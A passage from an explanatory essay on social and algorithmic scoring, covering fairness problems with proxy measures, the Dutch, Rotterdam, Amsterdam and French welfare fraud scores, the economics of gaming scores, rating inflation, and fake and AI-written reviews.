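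But thousands of people can read the same note, while each of a driver's passengers takes a different trip. The model also can't estimate who usually disagrees with whom unless people have rated many of the same things. A tenant may have had three landlords who have rated no other tenant in common.

People who divide opinion would do badly too. If 80 workers rate a union organiser 1 and 20 managers rate her 0, she gets a helpfulness of 0.2, the same as the partisan note, even if nobody accuses her of dishonesty. X can leave a divisive note unpublished, but a person without an approved rating may look suspicious to an employer. The system would also have to calculate a viewpoint for the organiser, which could amount to keeping a file on her politics.

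Agreement between opposing camps doesn't guarantee fairness either. Left-wing and right-wing landlords may be equally unwilling to let a flat to a former prisoner, and the model would treat their shared prejudice as a sign of quality. The model can correct only for the divisions it detects among the people who take part.

The method would be safer for rating specific claims about someone. People can check a claim such as "She cancelled the booking the night before" against evidence, and can reject it without judging her character. The method could also help to choose the criteria for a score. Drivers and passengers, or the residents of a city, could rate proposed rules as X's users rate notes, since both are texts that everyone can read. The operator would adopt only the rules that people who usually disagree found reasonable. The operator would still decide how much agreement was enough,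 and would hear only from those able to take part. Sambasivan and colleagues reported in 2021 that half of India's population had no internet access, and that most of those people were women, villagers and Adivasis.

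## Whether the measures are fair to everyone

A criterion that everyone accepts can still produce unfair scores, because nobody can observe honesty, reliability or need directly. The scorer has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in that may be more accurate for some people than for others. Deleting race, sex or nationality from the records doesn't solve this, because other recorded facts also differ between groups.

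### When spending stands in for illness

The best-documented example comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted each patient's future health spending. It did so because insurance records show exactly what patients cost but not how ill they are.

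Spending understated how ill Black patients were. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the level where the hospital automatically considered people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

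The software did not use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Comparing its predictions with actual bills would therefore not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they had separate data on patients' health. They calculated that if the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to make the software predict health as well as spending, the bias fell by 84%.

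The same thing can happen in a social score. A city that deducts points for traffic fines measures where the police patrol as well as how people drive, so two equally careless drivers can end up with different totals because one lives near a speed camera.

Bias can also enter through the facts a score uses for its prediction. Suppose a welfare office removes nationality from its records but still records who speaks limited Dutch, which describes 60% of immigrants and 2% of everyone else. If the model adds 10 points of risk for limited Dutch, immigrants get 6 extra points on average and everyone else gets 0.2. SCHUFA's points for 20 years at one address are a milder version of this problem, because nobody who moved to Germany five years ago can have earned them all.

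Removing every such fact would leave little to predict with. Deleting the protected trait can even make matters worse, because an operator that doesn't know who is an immigrant can't easily check how its score treats immigrants. It is safer to keep the trait out of the score but let an auditor use it for testing.

### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Even if a scorer has a perfect proxy and honest data, making the score treat two groups equally by one reasonable standard can make it treat them unequally by another.

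The problem became well known through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its results in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had marked 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. The company that sold COMPAS answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both statements were broadly correct.

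*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why. A simple case has two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants, where 20% of group A and 10% of group B have claimed money they shouldn't have. In each group, a score catches 60% of the true cases, and 60% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 120 | 60 |
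| Innocent people flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% (80 of 800) | 4.4% (40 of 900) |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the score flags. An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

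Chouldechova's formula shows that this is unavoidable. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, *s* the share of them that the score catches, and *v* the share of flags that are correct, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

When *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, the rates can differ only because of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for group A and 0.11 for group B. Group A's rate is therefore always 2.25 times group B's. A better score doesn't change that ratio, but it harms fewer people. If the score caught 90% of true cases and 90% of its flags were correct, it would wrongly flag 20 people in group A and 10 in group B, instead of 80 and 40.

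Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The first is that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the predicted outcome in every group. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. No score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

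An operator can equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but this creates new grounds for complaint. Lowering group B's cut-off until its rate is also 10% would flag 90 innocent people there instead of 40. Raising group A's cut-off instead would spare about 44 innocent people but miss more true cases, and a member of group B who was investigated could object that someone in group A with the same score was not.

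Neither a gap in false positive rates nor equally reliable flags are therefore enough to show whether a score is fair. The mathematics doesn't justify every gap, because the example assumes that the true rates are known, whereas a real agency knows only what its own checks have found. Suppose 10% of people in both groups had overclaimed, but the agency had checked 40% of group A and only 20% of group B. It would have found 40 cases in group A and 20 in group B. A model that treated everyone else as honest would rate group A as twice as risky, and the agency would send inspectors back there to find more.

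How much the gap matters also depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the agency asks them for one payslip, the extra burden on group A is a nuisance. If it stops their benefits until they prove their innocence, those 80 people may miss their rent, and changing the penalty will help them more than choosing a different definition of fairness.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands shows how much damage a severe penalty can do. Dutch parents can claim an allowance for most of the cost of childcare and must pay the rest themselves. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised many more. A parliamentary committee called its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government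 resigned the following month.

The authority began using a model in 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them what had raised a score, so they couldn't judge whether the suspicion made sense.

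Parents suffered most from the repayment demands that followed. If they couldn't document part of their own contribution, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a family that received €9,000 had to repay all of it if it couldn't prove that it had paid the last €300 of its share. The authority also refused many parents a manageable repayment plan because it had classed them as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a sympathetic judge could do little for them.

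The tax authority also kept a register of fraud signals, called FSV, with more than 270,000 people on it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. People on the register had trouble getting a decision they could contest. One person received a letter refusing compensation for being on it, and the Council of State had to rule that the letter counted as a decision open to judicial review.

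### The SyRI judgment

SyRI was a separate Dutch system for finding fraud in benefits, tax and employment. It combined records from different public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't tell residents when it had flagged them.

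On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, so neither the judges nor the people flagged could verify how it worked. The court recognised a risk that SyRI linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, but without that information it couldn't establish whether this had happened. The ruling is therefore good evidence that secrecy can make a scoring system unlawful, but only weak evidence that SyRI was biased.

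### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Rotterdam scored about 30,000 welfare recipients to decide whom to investigate, and stopped in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and the data behind it and rebuilt the scores. The model used 315 facts about each person and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

Some of those facts were only impressions. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that appearing shy to a social worker raised a person's assessed risk, as did limited Dutch. People didn't know whether the model had flagged them or why, but a flag could lead to an intrusive investigation and the loss of benefits. The city's own court of audit had warned in 2021 that using language skills could bias the results even if the data excluded nationality.

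Shyness is a poor proxy for dishonesty, and whether a claimant is judged shy depends on the social worker. A nervous claimant struggling in a second language may seem evasive to one social worker and polite to another. The model turned those opinions into numbers and combined them with a record of whom the city had chosen to investigate before. A larger sample of the same files would have had the same problem.

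Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications to find those that needed a closer look. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee then examined the applications it had selected. The city left out nationality, age and sex, consulted outside experts and tested the results for bias. It spent about €500,000. A council that included welfare recipients still opposed the project, because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects from the start.

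In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged too many people from immigrant backgrounds. The developers changed how much weight it gave to different past cases, which largely removed that bias in further tests. Amsterdam then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of the reporting project on the system. The model also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of its original bias.

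The city dropped Smart Check after the pilot. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city had found the system neither fair nor effective. The Pulitzer Center adds that the city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, access that few agencies would have given.

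Amsterdam's failure is more instructive than Rotterdam's because the city had taken most of the precautions that critics recommend. The model probably failed because the developers had corrected it on old files, and the new applicants differed from the people in them. It also had only a few thousand past investigations to learn from, and with so few, a correction for one group can easily create an error for another. Amsterdam at least found the problem in a pilot before relying on the model, a protection that applicants in Rotterdam did not have.

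### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, scores people on a much larger scale. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group that is suing the agency, says the system uses data on 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores a month. Having a low income, being unemployed, and receiving minimum-income or disability benefits all raise a household's score.

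Cnaf (2026) describes the score as an aid for choosing which files inspectors examine. The score doesn't stop anyone's payments by itself. Inspectors also pick files because the agency's computers or staff have found inconsistencies, or because someone outside the agency has reported a problem. For 2025, Cnaf reported 29.2 million checks and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover every kind of check, so they don't show how much fraud the score helped find.

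The score is also a doubtful proxy for fraud. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid. Someone with a steady salary reports the same income each time, while someone on short contracts has to keep reporting new figures and may get one wrong. A model that predicts overpayments will therefore tend to flag people with unstable incomes and complicated benefits, whether or not they meant to cheat.

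Single parents, most of whom are women in France, are a particular concern. In November 2025 Cnaf's ethics committee discussed whether the score discriminates indirectly, meaning that a seemingly neutral method puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. According to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025), single parents account for 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments. That could justify checking them more often than other households, but if they made up 40% of the people checked, the overpayments wouldn't explain the difference between 27% and 40%. The 27% would itself be too high if it came from checks that had already concentrated on single parents.

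The agency's director, Nicolas Grivel, defended targeting when committee members asked about bias. He argued that benefits depend on what people declare, which leads to errors and fraud, and that fraud weakens the system at the expense of those who rely on it (Cnaf, 2025, June minutes). This is a good reason to check claims, and also to look for mistakes that leave people underpaid.

La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. In a later brief, the coalition argues that the score breaches the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and discriminates directly and indirectly, including by sex, because of how it treats single-parent families. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. The coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would matter to welfare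 agencies across Europe.

Cnaf introduced a new model that same month and published its source code, having previously refused to disclose the code of a model in use. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomed the publication but called it insufficient, because Cnaf had acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. In their February 2026 brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026) and the other claimants point out that the study covered both the new model and the 2018 one. They were still waiting for the code of the 2018 model, which Cnaf was using when they sued. The case was still undecided, and they expected a public hearing in the spring.

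*La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by France's official defender of rights, the Défenseur des droits, accepts that agencies need to check claims, but finds that they only approximately justify the unequal treatment their algorithms produce and poorly evaluate the effects. For people selected for checks, a finding of fraud can bring a penalty, faster recovery of the debt and a refusal to write any of it off, and it removes the usual two-year limit on reclaiming money. Yet the rules are vague enough that an agency can call an unintentional mistake fraud, notices often give too little explanation, and what claimants say to the committees that decide on penalties has little effect.

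The report also questions where anti-fraud effort is directed, citing an official estimate that benefit recipients and other insured people account for about 36% of social security fraud, businesses and the self-employed for 52%, and health professionals for 12%. Even a reasonably accurate score for benefit claimants can be part of an unfair policy if the state watches them much more closely than it watches employers.

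### Whether people choose more fairly

Without a score, a lender would still have to choose whom to lend to, and a welfare agency would still have to choose whom to investigate. The agency's staff have prejudices of their own. The Rotterdam model's data on shyness came from social workers' notes, so the same impressions could have influenced investigations without any software.

The strongest evidence for scores comes from courts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with the predictions of a model that didn't use race. They estimated that following the model could have reduced jailing by up to 42% without increasing offences, including missed court dates, by people awaiting trial. It could also have reduced racial disparities among those jailed. These results are simulated,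 because nobody knows what the people judges jailed would have done if released. But the researchers accounted for this, and the estimated gain is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Having a person review a score doesn't guarantee a fairer result. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines a Kentucky reform that recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash payment. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In the hospital study, doctors who could see patients' records corrected only a small part of the bias in the spending score, far less than a model that predicted illness would have.

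There is less evidence of this kind for welfare, and the evidence from Amsterdam is unfavourable to the score. The city had listed more equal treatment among Smart Check's expected advantages, and promised to decide after the pilot whether it was better for residents than the existing method. The city went back to its caseworkers because it couldn't justify replacing them with this model, but that doesn't show that the caseworkers are fair.

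Scores have the advantage of being easier to test. Reporters could run Rotterdam's model on invented people who differed in one respect, such as their command of Dutch, and see how the result changed. Nobody can do that with a caseworker's judgment. But a biased model affects more files than a biased caseworker does, because it scores the whole city and makes the same mistake each time.

Choosing people at random would avoid both kinds of bias. Cnaf's ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean either random selection or a very rigorous justification for targeting. But the same number of random checks would find fewer true cases. In the example of the two groups, the score flags 300 people and finds 180 true cases, while checking 300 of the 2,000 people at random would find about 45. Random selection would treat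 both groups equally, but it would check 15% of the innocent people in each, compared with 10% and 4.4% under the score.

The agency could reduce that burden by making only some of its checks random. If it chose even a tenth of its cases at random, it would learn how common errors are among people the score doesn't flag. Both the agency and its critics need such a sample to determine whether single parents really make more mistakes or only face more inspections.

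### Which fault did the damage

The proxy caused nearly all the harm in the hospital case. Patients missed extra care because the software predicted the wrong thing. A right to appeal would have helped few of them, since most could not have known that sicker patients qualified only if their bills were higher. Proxies also determined who came under suspicion in Rotterdam and who was wrongly flagged in Amsterdam's pilot, and they help explain why people with unstable incomes in France face so many checks.

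In the Dutch childcare scandal, the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and made immigrant families more likely to suffer, but the all-or-nothing penalty caused most of the financial damage. Choosing families by lottery under the same rule would have ruined different families. If the authority had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the amount a family couldn't document, such as €300, the model would still have been unjust, but few families would have lost their savings or homes because of it.

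These mistakes could continue because people had no effective way to appeal. Dutch parents could go to court, but for years this did little to help them because the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. People flagged by SyRI or by Rotterdam's model had even less chance to appeal, because nobody told them they had been flagged. French claimants can respond to an accusation, but often without a proper explanation of what they allegedly did wrong.

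Even a good appeal corrects only one file at a time. A single mother in France who proves that she declared her income correctly can get her record cleared, but next month the agency will calculate another 13 million scores with the same model. To find out whether that model is unfair to single mothers, someone has to compare thousands of cases, using data that no individual claimant has.

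## Whether people game the score

Comparing thousands of cases can show that a score is accurate and fair, but only while people keep behaving as they did when the scorer collected the data. Once lenders or landlords act on the score, people have a reason to change whatever it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

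### Improvement, show and fraud

A borrower who wants a better credit score can pay off a debt, which makes her less likely to default. This is a real improvement, and lenders have good reason to welcome it.

She can also spread the same debt over more cards, an example from *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019). Credit scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use. If she owes $900 on one card with a $1,000 limit, she is using 90% of her credit. With three such cards, the same $900 is only 30%. Spreading the debt takes some effort and breaks no rule, but it doesn't make her more likely to repay. She could also forge a payslip, which is fraud.

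Spending money or effort to impress doesn't always make a score less accurate. For example, a long guarantee costs the seller of a good car less than it costs the seller of a bad one, so offering one is evidence of quality. Accuracy suffers when the ability to impress has little to do with the trait the score is meant to measure.

Chinese local points schemes reward many acts of this kind, such as giving money to charity in Changde or a television to a village near Rongcheng. The television benefits the village, but the gift is better evidence of the donor's wealth than of honesty. These rules show what residents could do for points, but not how many do it.

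### How much weight a score can bear

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how strongly a scorer should react to conduct that people can manipulate. In a simple version of their model, each person has a true reliability *r* and a gaming ability *g*. Both are measured from the average, are unrelated to each other and have a variance of 1. The scorer sees only the person's conduct, *a*, and multiplies it by a weight *w* to estimate *r*. People game more when conduct counts for more, so

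*a* = *r* + *wg*.

The score is *w* times *a*, or *wr* + *w*²*g*. It therefore differs from the person's true reliability by *w*²*g* − (1 − *w*)*r*. Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first part is the error from taking too little account of real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| Weight, *w* | Error from neglecting real differences | Error from gaming | Total error |
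|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no score) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody gamed the score, giving it full weight would work perfectly. When people do game it, full weight is no better than having no score, because an average person who is good at gaming it looks the same as a reliable person who is average at gaming it. The best weight is then about 0.59.

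Differences in gaming ability do the damage. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the scorer could simply subtract it.

A scorer will also find it hard to stay at a weight of 0.59. People game less at that weight, so their conduct is more informative, and a statistician using the new data would recommend a weight of 0.74. That change would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26 at first, but the error would rise to 0.37 once people adjusted. A scorer who kept refitting the formula would end up at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. Competition also pushes lenders toward a higher weight, since a bank that deliberately underused its data would lose business to one that didn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments might have reason to intervene.

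Higher stakes make these problems worse. If landlords and employers also start using a lender's score, and people game it twice as hard as a result, then *a* = *r* + 2*wg*. If the scorer keeps the weight at 0.59, the error more than doubles, to 0.65. Lowering the weight to 0.42, the new optimum, still leaves an error of 0.46. Each new use of a score can therefore make it less accurate for its original purpose. This is a strong argument against a general social score, even if the operator is honest and every criterion is fair.

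The model treats everything people do to raise their scores as worthless, so it leaves out real improvement. Frankel and Kartik accept that their conclusion can reverse if the ability to game the score is itself valuable. A student who is good at preparing for tests, for example, may also be good at preparing for university courses.

Many decisions are also yes or no. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models these as a game in which one player, Jury, announces a rule and another, Contestant, can then spend money or effort to alter his data. Jury tries to judge Contestant by his original data. Suppose a lender wants borrowers who truly score at least 700, and most people can add 20 points and would do so to get a loan. The lender can raise the cut-off to 720 and still accept most of the people it wants. But everyone whose true score is between 700 and 719 must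 now add enough useless points to reach 720, and those who can't are refused. Real cases are harder because people differ in what they can change and how much money or effort it takes. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

A scorer who combines several facts has more ways to limit gaming. Ball finds that the best such score underweights some facts, especially those that people differ most in their ability to distort, and overweights others so that it is still right on average. He cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation did better than one that ignored it.

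### Why nearly everyone has five stars

When a score consists of ratings, the raters themselves may distort it. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work, such as programming, and rate them afterwards. The share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which it had data.

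Other evidence suggests that improvement in the workers explains less than half of the rise in public ratings. The site had begun asking employers for a second, private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

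After ten months, the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually kept workers from knowing who had given each rating. Private ratings started to rise at once, though the tone of employers' written comments barely changed. Because the batches usually hid who gave a low rating, fear of workers' anger is an unlikely reason for the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm workers' prospects. As more workers get five stars, a four-star rating does more harm, so kind employers have even more reason to give five.

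eBay's buyers used to have a more selfish reason for keeping quiet. Until 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other openly, and whoever went second could see what the other had written. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from that period. When both sides complained, the seller had gone second more than 85% of the time, and sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

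Both sides complained in less than 1.2% of the cases in which both left feedback, but the threat of a complaint in return affected many more. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that about 21% of transactions left buyers at least mildly dissatisfied, but only 1.4% of buyers' ratings in their own American sample were not positive.

An experiment tested two changes to a rating system with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds in a laboratory market where sellers chose what quality to deliver after being paid. Under the old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Hiding each rating until both sides had finished raised that figure by 16%, which could have been chance. Adding a detailed rating that only buyers could give, and that sellers couldn't see individually, raised it by 27%.

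eBay introduced the detailed ratings in 2007. Sellers answered an open negative rating with a negative of their own 46.8% of the time. When a buyer left a positive open rating but gave the lowest marks in the hidden one, they did so 0.4% of the time. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest hidden marks were still publicly positive. eBay's present rule that sellers can give only positive ratings goes further still.

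Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. The result depends on the model being right about why people leave ratings, but it is plausible. When almost all ratings are positive, a complaint is very informative, provided that buyers look for it and an honest customer wrote it.

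### Bought reviews

In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed the trade in false ratings directly. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and review it favourably for compensation. Over nine months they found about 1,500 products promoted this way.

After sellers began recruiting people to write paid reviews, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers often cut prices and advertised at the same time, which could explain some of the increase. But in March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted an unusually large number of reviews, and by chance some sellers had just bought theirs. Compared with those sellers, sellers who bought reviews at other times improved their position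 in Amazon's sales rankings by about 16%.

Most of the sellers who bought fake reviews were apparently hiding poor products. Within eight weeks of the last post recruiting reviewers, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. Economists had suggested that fake reviews might be harmless if good sellers bought them to get noticed, much as they buy advertising, but then real customers should have kept giving high ratings.

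### Reviews written by AI

One person can now use a language model to write a thousand different reviews. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised rules banning fake reviews, including AI-generated ones (Fortune, 2024). Enforcing the rules is difficult because readers can't reliably tell which reviews are fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews from real ones. The language models it tested tended to label most reviews as real.

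Specialised detectors do better on familiar material. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports that a detector trained on AI-written reviews scored 99.98% on a standard measure of accuracy on similar texts, but did worse on a different collection. Estimates that rely on detectors therefore need caution. Pangram, which published *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, sells a detector. An AI-written review also isn't necessarily fake, since a real customer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up an honest opinion.

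*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) avoided the problem by not trying to identify AI text. It used 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, and compared reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified reviews, which are easier to fake. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models caused the change, and price cuts had little effect.

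Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies were attacking their rivals. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, which would leave mostly the complaints visible. Some of the complaints may also be real, since better models make it easier for customers with a grievance to write it up, and these customers may be less likely to go through verification. The effects were modest, but the data end in 2024, and today's models can browse websites and post without help.

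According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million reviews in 2024, Google 240 million, and Trustpilot about 4.5 million, or 7% of its total. Nobody knows how many fake reviews these companies missed or how many honest ones they deleted.

### Secrecy and the right to appeal

Secrecy can make a score harder to game, as scorers often argue in its defense, but it also leaves people unable to tell when the score is wrong. People with time, money or a good adviser tend to work out much of a hidden formula anyway, while everyone else has to guess. FICO's exact formula is a trade secret, for example, yet some Americans have made a hobby of reaching the maximum score.

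How much harm comes from publishing a score's criteria depends on what the score measures. If a lender discloses that missed payments lower a score, the obvious way to exploit this is to pay on time. Publishing SCHUFA's points for keeping the same bank is less helpful, because a customer may turn down a cheaper account to protect their score without becoming any safer to lend to. When a scorer fears that publication would ruin a criterion, it is often because people can meet it without being more reliable.

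Fraud checks are an exception. Trustpilot looks for suspicious patterns across hundreds of data points, and publishing those patterns would mostly help people who sell reviews. A reasonable approach is to tell people which facts count, roughly how much, and what their file contains, while keeping the methods for detecting forgery secret. Someone accused of forgery would still need to see the evidence against them or have an independent reviewer examine it.

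Ball's argument supports a different kind of secrecy, hiding a person's data from the lender, which also protects privacy. In his model, lenders do better when they see only the total, because a lender with all the details would be tempted to react to them too strongly, and borrowers would then game them more. But borrowers in the model know the formula, so the argument gives no reason to hide it from them.

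Anonymity makes ratings harder to appeal. A seller who doesn't know which buyer gave the lowest mark can't show that that buyer's parcel arrived on time. eBay's 2007 design limited the damage from one unfair mark by publishing only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. If a single anonymous complaint could lose someone a job, the system would need to let an independent person check the complaint.

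### What reduces gaming

Lower stakes reduce both fraud and the effort people put into looking good, because both become less worthwhile. A scorer can lower the stakes by limiting who may use the score or by reducing its consequences. Broad grades may also help. Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), in *Optimal Simple Ratings*, calculate that, under common assumptions about how quality varies, sorting sellers into two tiers captures at least half of the benefit of full disclosure, and five tiers typically capture over 90%. With five tiers, most people have nothing to gain from a few extra points, but those just below a boundary have a great deal to gain, so the consequences shouldn't change too sharply there.

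Audits work mainly against fraud. If a bought review is worth $100 to a seller and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $2,000 to deter it. If the chance is 50%, a penalty over $200 is enough. More frequent checks therefore allow milder penalties, which matters because inspectors sometimes accuse innocent people. Amazon's purge suggests that deleting bought reviews removes much of their value, but checking is expensive. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Amazon spent more than $500 million in one year fighting fake reviews.

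Requiring a verified transaction makes it more expensive to fake ratings in bulk and prevents a rival from posting a hundred complaints without buying anything. It does little against the Facebook groups, whose members actually bought the products. It also doesn't stop people from inflating ratings out of kindness or fear, since the employers and eBay buyers who did so were real customers.

The best protection against gaming is a measure that people can raise only by doing what it is meant to record. A courier's scan shows that a parcel arrived on time, and the surest way for a seller to collect these scans is to send parcels on time. A record of repaid loans comes close, although someone can take out a small loan they don't need just to improve their record. No such measure exists for kindness or civic virtue. A points scheme can count hours of volunteering, but those hours don't show whether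 the volunteer was useful.

Making only part of a score harder to game can increase gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that this can happen when the score sets a price, such as an interest rate, and most of the variation in the score comes from gaming. Lenders trust the improved score more and respond to it more strongly, so people gain more by gaming the parts that can still be manipulated. When the score only ranks people for a fixed number of places, making part of it harder to game always reduces gaming in their model. A lender that adds one verified fact to an easily gamed score should therefore respond only modestly to changes in the total score until it has made the other parts harder to game.

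### Who loses most

Even the best weight in Frankel and Kartik's model, 0.59, leaves some people worse off than they deserve. For example, a woman who is one unit above average in reliability and one unit below average in gaming ability has a conduct value of 0.41. A man of average reliability who is one unit above average in gaming ability has a value of 0.59, so he outranks her although she is more reliable.

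In real systems, people who are less able to game a score are likely to have less money or less time. A borrower who can get only one credit card can't spread a debt over three. In Meritown, a retired official can volunteer for 300 hours more easily than a single parent with two jobs. Frankel and Kartik note that richer families can give their children both a better education and more coaching for tests, so a gamed score may exaggerate an existing advantage. People who don't know they are being scored can't respond to the score at all.

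Honest sellers lose too, because being willing to cheat makes it easier to game the score. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products, in which case the score favours the sellers it was meant to expose. AI could reduce some differences between sellers, for instance by helping an honest seller with poor English answer a complaint as fluently as a large company would, but it doesn't reduce differences in their willingness to cheat.

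Small businesses are the most vulnerable to fake negative reviews. One fake one-star review lowers the average of a café with ten five-star reviews to 4.6, while a chain with a thousand five-star reviews stays at 5.0 after rounding. The chain can probably also pay someone to dispute the fake review.

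## Whether a limited score stays limited

Privacy scholars call the spread of data or a score beyond its original use "function creep". In Frankel and Kartik's model, each new use of a score leads to more gaming and makes the score less accurate for its original purpose. This loss of accuracy should discourage operators from extending their scores to new uses, but an operator collects the fees from any new kind of customer, while much of the harm falls on the people scored. Critics of scoring therefore expect limits to erode over time, and defenders reply that the law can keep those limits in place.

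### Why scores spread

Records are expensive to collect but cost almost nothing to copy. A credit agency that already has files on most adults can supply those files to landlords at once, whereas a landlords' association would need years to build its own.

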